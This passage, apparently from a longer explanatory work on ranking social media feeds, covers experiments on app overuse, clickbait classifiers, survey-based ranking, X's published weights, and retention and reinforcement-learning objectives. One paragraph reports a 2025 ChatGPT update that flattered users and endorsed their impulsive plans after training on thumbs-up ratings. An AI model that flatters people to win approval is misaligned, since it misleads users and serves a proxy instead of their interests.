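Using the apps less made people feel only a little better. The payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group past about 4 people in 100. The improvement came mainly from better concentration and less distraction, with no significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. The limits had a smaller effect on the index that was not statistically significant.

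Experiments in which people deactivated their accounts had similar results. A 2020 study by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues found that four weeks without Facebook raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. In a 2025 study, an extra five weeks without Facebook or Instagram raised a related index by about 0.05 standard deviations. These gains are small, but well-being should have fallen if the services benefited users as much as their heavy use suggests.

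The self-control experiment has several limits. It took place early in the Covid pandemic, before short videos were as common as they are now, and its participants were not representative of American adults. The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, so adding such a tool to a phone without that guidance would probably do less.

None of these experiments changed how the apps ranked posts, so they can't show how much of the overuse comes from engagement ranking. Notifications, autoplay or friends' messages might produce much of it however posts were ranked. In March 2026, Meta and Google were found liable in *K.G.M. v. Meta et al.*, a case about design, for deliberately building addictive platforms.

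### The case for trusting what people choose

People choose to use these services, and most do not seem to regret it. In the 2020 experiment, about 42 percent of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones, and only 19 percent thought their phones made their lives worse. The brief puts the cost of self-control problems with social media at about $20 billion a year in the United States. It also cites estimates that individual platforms give their American users benefits worth from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. On these figures, someone can spend too long on a platform and still be much better off with it than without it.

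Such estimates may overstate the benefit, because one person's use affects other people's. A student might demand $50 to leave a platform that all her classmates use, mainly because she would miss their plans and jokes. That $50 would count as a benefit of the platform, even if she would prefer that the platform did not exist. Allcott and colleagues did not model this effect, but they note that if one person's use draws in others, self-control problems would increase total use by more than they estimated.

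Regret is also hard to measure. People in the experiment's survey said they browsed social media too much, but they also said they exercised and saved too little. Some answers may reflect what people feel they ought to say. Participants knew whether they were receiving payments or had the tool, which could have influenced their reports of feeling less addicted. Their choice to give up money for the tool is better evidence than the surveys, because it cost them something.

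A deeper objection is that the impulsive self's preferences may count too. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered self's preferences as the user's "actual" preferences, which they present as a perspective they adopted rather than a finding. But suppose someone plans to go to bed at ten and stays up laughing at videos until eleven. The impulsive self enjoyed that hour, and it isn't obvious that only the plan should count. In the table for the two-selves model, a user with p = 0.8 watches four unwanted items, each counted as a loss of 1. If the impulsive self's pleasure also counted and was worth more than 1 per item, the longer session would be better.

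Setting a limit is also behaviour, so revealed preference can support both the limit and the use that exceeds it. Someone who sets a 30-minute limit in the morning and wants to exceed it at night has revealed two conflicting preferences. The estimate of 48 minutes a day depends on giving priority to the morning preference, because Allcott and colleagues define a self-control problem as consuming more than one would have chosen in advance.

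## Surveys, clickbait classifiers and weighted scores

A platform often can't tell from behaviour alone whether a reader stayed with an article because it was good or because it left the answer until the end. People can tell, so platforms began adding human judgements to their behavioural data. Staff label headlines, and users answer a question about a video they have just watched. These judgements are far too few to rank a feed directly, so engineers train a model to predict them for every other item, then decide how much weight to give these predictions relative to predicted clicks and viewing time.

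### Facebook's clickbait classifier

In 2014, Facebook began demoting links that people quickly came back from. In August 2016, *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (Peysakhovich and Hendrix, 2016) acknowledged that pages were still relying on clickbait and announced a system that would recognise it from the wording of the headline. *You'll Never Guess What Facebook Is Doing to Reduce Clickbait* (Ingram, 2016) counted this as the company's fourth or fifth attempt to reduce clickbait in two years.

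A team at Facebook first sorted tens of thousands of headlines by whether they withheld information that readers needed to understand what the article was about, as in "You'll Never Believe Who Tripped and Fell on the Red Carpet…". The team also checked whether each headline exaggerated the article in a way that created misleading expectations. Its example was "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!", when apples are bad only for people who eat too many. Team members checked one another's labels. Software then identified phrases that were common in the clickbait headlines but not in the others, much as many email filters identify spam phrases.

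The announcement gives no formula, but a simple spam filter works like this:

odds of clickbait, given a phrase = odds before × (share of clickbait headlines with the phrase ÷ share of other headlines with it)

Suppose one headline in ten is clickbait, and "what happens next" appears in 3 percent of clickbait headlines and 0.1 percent of the rest. The odds that any given headline is clickbait are 1 to 9. The phrase is 30 times as common in clickbait, so the odds for a headline containing it are 30 to 9, a probability of 77 percent.

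Facebook used the results to find pages and websites that consistently posted clickbait, and showed all links from them lower in the feed until they stopped. This did not affect pages that posted only the occasional misleading headline, so Babu, Liu and Zhang (2017), in *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines*, also scored individual posts. They judged withholding and exaggerating separately instead of together, which they had found worked better, and began testing the system in more languages. The separation probably helped because the two tricks use different words. A headline that calls ginger tea the secret of everlasting youth exaggerates but withholds nothing, and its wording is unlike that of a headline about what "she" saw under her couch cushions.

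A list of phrases also can't compare a headline with its article, so it can't detect exaggeration in sober language. Publishers can avoid the listed phrases and still withhold the information that readers click to find. People can also disagree about whether a headline is clickbait. Social Media Today's *Facebook updates news feed algorithm further limit reach clickbait* questions whether the label fits a headline announcing that Google can identify objects in photos, followed by "here's how it works". That headline tempts readers to click, but it also tells them what the article is about.

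The Christian Science Monitor's *You won't believe what Facebook is doing to clickbait headlines* described the change as a step further into editorialising, since the earlier system had only recorded what readers did. That is fair, although Facebook could cite surveys in which users asked for clearer headlines. The classifier's performance is harder to judge because neither announcement reports how much clickbait it removed or how many honest headlines it demoted.

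Leaked documents describe an experiment in which Facebook switched off many of its quality scores for a random group of users. Removing the scores for clickbait and for "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show adverts, had the largest effect. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4 percent more posts than others, so demoting clickbait reduced engagement somewhat, at least at first. The documents are among the evidence in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), by Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, who met for a day with specialists from seven large platforms and then documented as much of the discussion as they could from public sources.

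### Asking the user

Staff can judge whether a headline is honest, but not whether a particular reader was glad to have clicked on it. A week after announcing its clickbait classifier, Facebook announced that it would also use readers' own ratings (Poynter, 2016). Members of its Feed Quality Program rated each story in their feeds from one to five for how informative it was, and Facebook used the ratings to predict which stories each user would find informative. It later asked users whether a post was "worth your time" or "good for the world".

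YouTube asks viewers what they thought of a video. Cristos Goodrow wrote in 2021 that the company measures "valued watchtime", which counts time spent on a video only if the viewer rates it four or five stars. Unlike ordinary watch time, this measure leaves out hours that the viewer regrets.

Survey answers depend heavily on the question. Specialists at the workshop said that people rarely choose anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, the same problem that had made YouTube's star ratings uninformative by 2009. One YouTube survey therefore offered mostly positive options: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". "Worth your time" is a low bar and doesn't separate somewhat worthwhile items from very worthwhile ones. Asking people whether a post makes them angry also gets different answers from asking whether it would make other people angry.

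A platform can therefore try different questions until it gets the answers it wants. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company could search for an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey did not independently confirm those measures, although users' agreement with them is still some evidence in their favor.

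### From a few answers to every impression

Hardly any impression comes with a survey answer, so a platform that wants to rank by surveys has to predict the missing ones:

1. It asks its question after a small random sample of impressions.
2. It stores each answer with what it knows about the user and the item, and with behaviour such as likes.
3. It trains a model to predict the answers from the stored information.
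4. When it ranks a feed, the model estimates how this user would answer about each candidate, and the estimate goes into the score.

Predicting survey answers is in principle the same as predicting clicks, but there is much less data, and opinions are harder to predict. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4 percent of the variation. If an item's prediction is one standard deviation above average, the actual answers will on average be only about a fifth of a standard deviation above average.

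Even a model this weak can improve a feed, because a ranker picks the candidates with the highest predictions. Out of 1,500 candidates, the highest prediction would typically be more than three standard deviations above average. If the relationship between predictions and users' answers held that far from the average, users' answers about that candidate would be about two thirds of a standard deviation better than average. That assumption becomes doubtful once creators learn what raises the model's predictions.

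Random sampling gives surveys an advantage over likes and comments, most of which come from a small minority of users. But a platform can only choose at random whom to ask, and people decide whether to answer. In the earlier example, headline B satisfies 80 percent of the people who click and slideshow C satisfies 30 percent. Suppose that 2 percent of satisfied people and 1 percent of disappointed people answer the survey. Out of 10,000 clicks on C, 3,000 satisfied people return 60 answers and 7,000 disappointed people return 70, so C appears to satisfy 46 percent. By the same calculation, B appears to satisfy 89 percent, so the survey overstates satisfaction by 16 percentage points for C and 9 for B.

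Surveying more people would not remove this error. Platforms can give extra weight to groups that answer less often, such as a particular age group, but this helps only if satisfied and dissatisfied members of each group are equally likely to answer.

Sparse data causes another error. A new video has no survey answers, so the model has to rely on answers about similar videos, and models trained on few examples usually predict close to the average. As a result, they overrate bad items and underrate good ones. Several platforms found that one model worked better for some kinds of content or users than for others (cats versus politics, for example), so they might need to collect more answers where it did badly.

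### Adding the predictions together

The predicted survey answer can then join the predicted clicks and likes in a weighted score, the kind of sum that X uses:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

Each P is a predicted probability and each w is its weight, which is negative for actions that suggest displeasure. Facebook's 2018 point values had the same form. Cunningham and colleagues add that a full ranking formula often contains hundreds more terms and adjustments.

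YouTube's engineers described a variant in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019). A single neural network predicts both engagement, such as clicks and viewing time, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. Predicting several outcomes at once can make each prediction worse if the outcomes have little in common. The network therefore contains several smaller networks, called experts, and learns a separate mixture of them for each outcome. The engineers combined the predictions by "weighted multiplication" instead of addition and set the weights by hand. The paper doesn't give the weights, so readers can't tell how much satisfaction counted in the ranking.

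For TikTok, the best description comes from a leaked document. In December 2021 Ben Smith of *The New York Times* reported on an explanation that TikTok's engineers had written for colleagues, which included this formula:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playing time) × V(playing time) + P(play) × V(play)

E stands for expected playing time and V for the value TikTok puts on each outcome. None of the four terms is a survey answer. The document called the formula highly simplified and did not give the values. It is evidence of how TikTok ranked videos in 2021, not of its current weights.

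X has published more, though in stages. According to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, the first version of its 2023 weights made a reply worth 27 retweets and a reply that the tweet's author answered worth 75. The 13.5 figure for a reply appears to come from a revision soon afterwards, since the Knight First Amendment Institute found that Twitter had already updated the file once. According to heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, X's January 2026 release still used a weighted sum but left out the weights.

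X finally added the weights on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists the main ones:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
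| Following a link to another site | 0.2 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Pressing "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Some readers concluded from the table that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note the next day explaining that each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have taken it. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large negative weight to have much effect on the score. If a user has a 2 percent chance of liking a post and a 0.002 percent chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.01 to the score and the report subtracts less than 0.005.

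The formula gives users some control, because marking posts as uninteresting should lower the scores of similar ones. X also tries to stop groups from using reports to suppress posts. It counts a negative reaction only if the post appeared in the user's home feed, so people who coordinate to report a post they opened from a link in a group chat should have little effect on its ranking.

X then multiplies the total scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and reduces the scores of further posts by the same author to as little as a quarter of their original value. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X withheld from the release the models that use Grok, its AI system, to predict whether posts break the rules, so that spammers could not learn to avoid them.

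The weights have already changed. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, says a release from late 2026 weights a like at 0.708 and "Not interested" at −55.72. He is a creator who reads the code with the help of a chatbot, so his account needs confirmation. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of a feed, and "Not interested" fell from 86 times the weight of a like in August to 79 times in this release. Mick presents the change as a harsher penalty, which is true only in comparison with the week before.

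Mick also found labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. X says that under one label, predicted replies no longer count towards the post's score. X did not publish the final setting that turns this rule on, so Mick could not confirm that it was active. Facebook had acted against engagement bait in a similar way since 2017.

### What a satisfied click is worth

The earlier example can now include a survey. Suppose that the platform knows how many people each item satisfies and ranks by:

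score = seconds per impression + w × satisfied clicks per impression

Per impression, B averages 5.4 seconds and 0.048 satisfied clicks, while C averages 9.6 seconds and 0.024 satisfied clicks. The weight w is the number of seconds that one satisfied click counts as.

| w | Score of B | Score of C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 9.6 | C |
| 100 | 10.2 | 12.0 | C |
| 175 | 13.8 | 13.8 | Tie |
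| 300 | 19.8 | 16.8 | B |

The slideshow ranks first if w is below 175 and loses that place if w is above it. Click and survey data can't show which side of 175 is right, because the choice depends on how much the platform values satisfied readers compared with time on the page. If a company adds a survey to its formula with a weight of 50, the slideshow will still rank first, even though the company can truthfully say that it now ranks by satisfaction.

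Errors in the survey change the threshold. With the earlier uneven response rates, B appears to bring 0.053 satisfied clicks per impression and C 0.037. Because this difference is smaller, B now scores higher than C only if w is above about 256. At w = 200 the platform would show the slideshow even though its own values favour the article.

A cautious model can do more damage. Suppose it is trained on few survey answers and moves its predictions only a fifth of the way from the two items' average of 55 percent towards the truth. It then predicts that B satisfies 60 percent of its clickers and C 50 percent. Because C gets more clicks, its predicted number of satisfied clicks per impression is now also higher, at 0.040 against 0.036 for B. C therefore ranks above B at every weight, and raising w increases its lead.

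Many companies would like to find the weights that keep people coming back for months, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, there is no agreed way to do this. Each set of weights would need a large, long experiment, so companies can test only a few. Comparing existing users is easier, but people who comment a lot differ from others in many ways besides how the feed treats them. Specialists tended to agree that actions requiring effort or intent, such as a long comment or a bookmark, should count for more than a like, though in Mick's reading of X's code, a bookmark adds nothing to a post's score.

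### Inferring value from "See less often"

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* proposes a way to avoid setting every weight by hand. Milli and colleagues treat value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each recommendation, and use everything the user did to estimate the probability that the user valued it. The method needs one trusted signal, called an anchor, to connect behaviour to value. They tested the method on notifications that Twitter sent about other people's tweets. Their anchor was the "See less often" button, which they assumed nobody presses on a notification they value.

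A simplified version shows how the inference works. Suppose users value half of all notifications, which is also the starting point the researchers chose. Then for any behaviour, such as replying:

P(reply) = ½ × P(reply, if valued) + ½ × P(reply, if not valued)

The platform can observe the left side of the equation. The people who pressed "See less often" did not value the notification, so the platform can use their behaviour to estimate the last term. If 1 percent of all users reply but only 0.1 percent of those who pressed the button do, the equation gives a reply rate of 1.9 percent for valued notifications. If a user replied, there would then be a 95 percent chance that they valued the notification.

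The simplified version breaks down for clicks, because people often open a notification to see what it is before they dismiss it. Suppose 40 percent of all users click, but 90 percent of those who press the button do. The equation then gives an impossible click rate of −10 percent for valued notifications. The researchers' simplest model similarly gave almost every behaviour a negative probability of value. They fixed this with a diagram of which behaviours lead to which others. The results became plausible once the diagram included arrows from clicking and opening to "See less often".

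The full method relies on several assumptions about the anchor:

- Whatever else users did, the chance that they press the button depends on whether they valued the notification.
- Pressing the button does not lead to any of the other recorded behaviours.
- Once someone has pressed it, knowing whether they clicked first adds nothing about whether they valued the notification.

The researchers fitted the model to three days of data. It put the chance that the user had valued the notification at 65 percent if they clicked on it, 77 percent if they watched a video, 80 percent if they stayed more than six seconds, and 93 percent if they replied. The model also captured an interaction between signals that a weighted sum would miss. Spending a long time in the app was strong evidence of value if the notification had brought the user there (91 percent), but not if the user was already in the app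 when they clicked on it (64 percent).

These estimates depend on assumptions that may not hold. Someone might press "See less often" on a good notification because they get too many. The researchers also had to assume what share of the content was valuable in two sets of past notifications. They used zero for those sent at random and half for those chosen by an algorithm, and they warn that this step is suitable only for a rough estimate. The estimate for replies is especially doubtful because the model includes whether someone replied but not what they wrote. An angry reply therefore counts as much as a grateful one unless angry users also press the button.

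Milli and colleagues judged the model by whether its results made sense, for example whether a retweet counted for more than a click. They reasonably declined to test it against engagement, since value is supposed to differ from engagement. But they had revised the diagram after an earlier version gave implausible results, so the plausibility of the final version is weak evidence. They suggest comparing the model's estimates with survey answers, which would be a stronger test. The method still depends on the platform's judgement, because the platform has to choose an anchor and a diagram instead of a dozen weights, though these choices are at least easier to argue about.

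### What platforms found when they used these signals

Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop were already predicting users' survey answers. Some of the best evidence of the effects comes from Facebook's internal documents. In a 15-day test in 2020, the company used predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to help rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. Another change used simple negative feedback, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post, to predict which posts a user would dislike. Answers to the "worth your time" question improved by 3.3 percent, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8 to 10 percent.

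That second result is encouraging because the signal came from a button but the improvement appeared in surveys. It also suggests that negative feedback is worth collecting even though people rarely give it. Facebook found that people used negative reactions about half a percent as often as positive ones. On most platforms, only a few percent of users use any ranking control besides following accounts, although one platform increased that number as much as tenfold by making its controls easier to find. Some people report or block content to reduce an opponent's reach, so platforms cap these signals or give less weight to users they don't trust.

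Platforms have also looked at who engages with an item, not just how many people do. In a Facebook study, comments that got reactions from people of varied politics tended to be of much better quality than comments that appealed to one side. A provocative comment can get plenty of likes from allies, but it is harder for it to win approval from opponents.

The specialists found it much harder to change how people felt about a service as a whole. Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 percent. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users who had received the changes and a group that had gone without them for six months. One internal document described such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

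Cunningham and colleagues recommend wider use of item surveys and better measures of quality. Their case is reasonable but rests on selective evidence. Much of what the specialists reported is private, and the public part comes largely from leaked Facebook documents. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term return visits, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

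### When people approve of the wrong thing

Item surveys usually appear right after the item, so they record approval in the moment, whereas user welfare depends on considered judgement. A person can answer sincerely and still disagree with the answer a day later. Someone might honestly give four stars to each of forty short videos and then regret the evening, and the surveys would miss this regret because they cover only individual videos. In-the-moment approval is therefore also a proxy, and a system that optimises it can find ways to win approval without being useful.

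OpenAI documented such a case in a chatbot. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that the new version flattered them and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

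The update combined several changes, and OpenAI did not publish the effect of each, so it's unclear from this case how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the A/B tests looked good, and OpenAI released it. Those tests relied on users' ratings and on how much people used the model, so a version that had learned to please people in the moment was likely to pass.

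## Rewarding return visits over months

A user can give each of forty videos four stars, regret the evening spent watching them, and not open the app the next day. Platforms therefore also judge recommendations by retention, meaning whether users come back over days, weeks or months. Common measures are the number of people who use a service each day or month and the number of sessions per user. Platforms reason that people leave services that disappoint them, so a recommender that keeps them coming back for months is probably serving them well.

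Return visits are a late signal. They are also a weak one, because people stop using an app for other reasons too, such as going on holiday or changing jobs. It is also hard to attribute a return visit, or the lack of one, to a single item. If a user sees 300 posts in a week and doesn't return the next month, you can't tell from the log which of them, if any, drove the user away.

### When short-run and long-run measures disagree

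A fault in an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, caused it to show people very poor results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that the company's two main business measures improved, with queries per user rising by over 10 percent and revenue per user by over 30 percent. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more adverts because the adverts looked relevant by comparison.

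Bing's managers wanted a larger share of all searches, so the researchers split monthly queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

An A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so it can't measure whether that number would grow. Queries per session is ambiguous, since a rise may mean frustration and a fall may mean that people gave up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore chose sessions per user as the main measure to increase, reasoning that satisfied people search more often. They had inferred from this one fault that poor results would eventually drive people to competitors, and a later experiment supported that prediction. When Bing deliberately made its results less relevant, people at first put more effort into refining their queries, then came back less often.

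People learn to ignore adverts. Showing more of them brings in more clicks at once, but may make users less willing to click in future. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain how Google separated the two effects. One group of users saw a changed set of adverts, usually for about three months, while a control group saw the ordinary ones. Then both groups saw the same adverts. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what users had learned.

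This design gives no results until the treatment ends, so the researchers added a second comparison. Each day they showed the changed adverts to a new random sample of people who were used to the ordinary ones, and compared this sample with the group that had been seeing the changed adverts from the start. Across ten changes to the system, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level that depended on the quality of the adverts they had seen. Google later cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues, who worked on search advertising at Google, say that both users and the business benefited.

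*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Huang, Reiley and Riabov, 2024) reports an experiment on how adverts affected listening on Pandora, a music service. The experiment divided almost 35 million listeners into nine groups, and the group with the most adverts got more than twice as many as the group with the fewest. After 21 months, adverts had reduced listening about three times as much as a month-long test would have suggested.

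In a trial, Facebook sent one group of users only a few notifications, chosen for their relevance, for example because a model predicted that the user would rate them five out of five. These people used Facebook less at first. According to the company's analysts, quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), their usage then gradually rose, and after a year it was higher than among people who received the usual number. The group that received fewer notifications was also more satisfied.

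The effects of ranking changes can also reverse over time. Facebook switched off many quality scores, including the one for clickbait, for some users. After a month these users saw slightly more posts, but Cunningham and colleagues add that after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks. By three months it had recovered and was higher than in a group without the change.

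Such reversals seem uncommon. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most of them thought that short-run and long-run effects usually point the same way, and that the literature exaggerates reversals because they are interesting. In 200 tests at Netflix, results at two weeks and at two months led to the same decision 95 percent of the time.

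That is good evidence for ordinary product changes, but a comparison that ends at two months could not have detected a reversal like the one in Facebook's quality experiment. The participants also named changes to content quality as one of the few areas where reversals are more common. Clickbait is a content quality problem, so the evidence applies least to decisions about demoting it.

### Holdout groups and surrogates

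The most direct way to measure retention is with a holdout group, a random set of users who go without a change or series of changes for months or years. Several platforms have kept such groups on roughly chronological feeds. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users spent much less time on the services and came back less often, and that the difference persisted. In Twitter's group, which began in 2016, users saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day. So engagement ranking increases retention compared with a chronological feed, although the rankings tested also included quality scores and other adjustments.

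A holdout that covers many changes can't show which of them mattered, and a platform can't run a separate holdout for each change. Large platforms run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, typically for three days to three months each. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes around a month to reach half its final size. If the effect followed an exponential curve, a one-week test would detect only about 15 percent of the final effect.

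Engineers therefore look for a surrogate, a short-term measure that predicts the long-term one. The simplest is the same measure over a shorter period, such as daily users in the first week. Workshop participants found this hard to beat. They distrusted elaborate formulas, partly because nobody could explain to managers why the number had changed.

Another approach is to search past data for behaviour that precedes return visits and use it as a surrogate for them. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) cites work by Wang and others (2022) on five surrogates at a large video service. These included "high-quality consumption", based on time spent, and "repeated consumption", based on returning to the same item. A ranking model can learn from such behaviour within days, whereas data on who stays takes months to collect.

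But behaviour that predicts return need not cause it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 percent of people who save a recipe come back the following month, against 40 percent of those who don't. A new ranking raises the share of people who save one from 10 to 15 percent. The surrogate forecast is:

change in return rate = 5 percent × (60 − 40) = 1 percentage point

If people who save recipes return more often only because they are keen cooks with free time, persuading others to save recipes won't make them return more often. Using saves as a surrogate for return visits also misses any effect on return visits that doesn't come through saving. If the new ranking comes with irritating notifications, for example, people may save more recipes and still leave.

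Sigerson and colleagues cite a test of this problem on real data, which compared the results of Pandora's experiment with estimates from several statistical methods that used only ordinary records of listeners' behaviour. The estimates were often wrong, and sometimes had the wrong sign. Platforms can instead learn surrogates from past experiments, where random assignment removes the difference between keen cooks and everyone else, but few have run enough long ones.

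*DCEO* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tries to address this in the search engine of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. It trains one model to predict a user's later purchases from the user's characteristics and a surrogate score. A second model then adjusts the surrogate so that a given percentage increase in it produces the largest increase in purchases predicted by the first model. In a 41-day A/B test, this raised the value of sales by 0.36 percent compared with the usual surrogate. The test is sound evidence that the method increases sales, but the first model learns from logged behaviour, so its causal estimates are limited by its information about how shoppers differ.

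### Learning from a reward that comes later

Reinforcement learning can take delayed results into account without a hand-picked surrogate. Its objective is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

long-term value = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward from the current session, r₁ is the reward from the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count.

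Suppose sensational videos keep a user watching for 10 minutes, but leave only a 50 percent chance that the user ever comes back. Better ones hold the user for 6 minutes with an 80 percent chance of return. If the platform keeps showing the same kind and each minute counts as one unit of reward, the sum works out as:

long-term value = minutes per session ÷ (1 − γ × chance of return)

| γ | Sensational videos | Better videos |
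|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 13.3 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 18.2 | 21.4 |
| 1 | 20 | 30 |

A system that considers only the current session chooses the sensational videos, as does one with a discount factor γ of 0.5. It chooses the better videos only if γ is high enough to give future visits sufficient weight.

In practice, the system has to learn these values. After each session, it moves its estimate toward the reward it received plus its new, discounted estimate of the value of the user's later sessions. Over many users, these corrections pass credit for a return visit back to the recommendations that came before it. A poor video shown just before someone happened to return also gets credit, but such coincidences should average out over millions of sessions.

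The choice of reward still matters when a system plans further ahead. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) reports a YouTube test of SlateQ, a system that maximised total engagement over several days. Zhang and colleagues summarise another system, AURO, which turns the time until a user's next session into a reward at the end of the current one and credits it to earlier ranking decisions. Both systems could learn to change users' tastes if doing so increased their reward, as the long-term recommender did in Carroll's simulation.

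### Pinterest's downstream rewards

Pinterest, where people collect pictures called Pins, uses a compromise between surrogates and reinforcement learning. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) argue that reinforcement learning needs too much data and too much custom design for each part of the app. They give ordinary ranking models extra outcomes to predict, based on what users do after seeing a Pin.

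To choose these outcomes, the team studied people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4 percent of them became regular users, meaning they used it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers trained a model to predict from one day's behaviour who would become a regular user. Given one person who did and one who didn't, the model scored the first higher 65 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

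More clicking predicted less regular use once the researchers divided each person's actions by the number of Pins shown and compared the result with that person's usual rate. Before this adjustment, clicks had seemed to predict regular use. After it, lightly sampling many subjects also predicted less regular use, while saving Pins and moving from one Pin to related ones still predicted more regular use.

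The team built three kinds of reward:

- **Deeper sessions.** A Pin earns credit for what the user saves, downloads or screenshots later in the session, with less credit for later actions. With a discount of 0.9 per step and one point per save, saves at the second and fourth steps would earn 0.9 + 0.73 = 1.63 points.
- **Abandoned close-ups.** A Pin loses credit if users enlarge it, leave almost at once and do nothing of value afterwards. The limit is 1 second for core users and 0.5 seconds for others.
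- **New interests.** A Pin earns credit if the user engages with it and it is unlike everything in the user's established interests.

The engineers added predictions of the first two to the home feed's weighted score, with a negative weight for abandoned close-ups. For new interests, they instead doubled the weight of the relevant training examples. They tuned the score to improve measures related to retention while holding immediate engagement steady.

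Each test on the home feed used 1.5 percent of traffic for three to four weeks. The main measure was "successful sessions", in which the user took at least one action such as running a search, saving a Pin or enlarging one.

| Reward | Successful sessions | Time in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions (downloads and screenshots) | +0.36% | +0.10% |
| Abandoned close-ups | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| New interests | +0.10% | +0.15% |

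Rewarding deeper sessions also raised the number of weekly users by about 0.1 percent. Pinterest has since extended the approach to search, related Pins and notifications, where weekly users rose by about 0.11 percent.

The first version of the penalty for abandoned close-ups used a limit of 1 second for everyone, and it failed. The home feed's overall figures improved, but the team kept measuring and found that engagement and retention were falling among less active users. The separate limits fixed this, at least for the month of the second test.

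These are real gains on a very large service, but most are gains in activity, and the tests are short for a system meant to increase long-term retention. Facebook's notification trial needed a year to show its final result, so a few weeks of extra visits from Pinterest's notifications prove little about the long run. The case for rewarding deeper sessions also rests partly on a correlation. People came back a median of 2.2 hours sooner after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones, but enthusiasts both stay longer and return sooner. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence isn't causal. They call the path from Pin to related Pin a "rabbit hole", and their data don't show whether users are glad to be in one or can't stop.

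### Does coming back mean being better off?

The experiments on notifications, adverts and clickbait support using retention as a goal. In each case the company gave up some immediate activity for something users said they wanted or would plausibly prefer, and long-run use held up or improved. Retention also captures the abrupt departures in the two-selves model, which session length does not reveal until it is too late.

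Kohavi and colleagues' argument, however, depends on users being able to go elsewhere. A person who is unhappy with Bing can try Google in seconds, while someone who leaves a social network also leaves friends, groups and years of photographs. In simplified form, a user stays as long as:

value of the service + cost of leaving ≥ value of the best alternative

Suppose the service is worth 10 to a user and the best alternative is worth 8. If the user loses nothing by leaving, they go once the service is worth less than 8. If they would lose something worth 5 by leaving, the platform can let the service's value fall to 3 without losing them, and the retention figures will not change as it falls. If the alternative gets worse, perhaps because the platform buys it, the value can fall further.

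Retention is most informative about people who are close to leaving. A change that slightly annoys millions of committed users but persuades a few wavering ones to stay will raise retention. Retention can also fall when a service solves someone's problem for good, as when a dating app finds a user a partner.

Habit weakens the link further, since the experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggested that app use is partly habitual. A platform can also prompt visits without improving the feed. Pinterest tested badges, the small counters on an app's icon, for more than a year. They raised the number of daily users by 7 percent at first and by 2.5 percent later. Judged by retention, this was a lasting gain and far larger than any from Pinterest's new rewards, but it is hard to believe that badges did users more good than better recommendations would.

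Twitter tested its algorithms on whether people came back and still ended up with the angrier timeline that Milli's team measured. People in the chronological holdout groups do come back less, but this could be because their feeds are less useful or because those feeds encourage less compulsive use.

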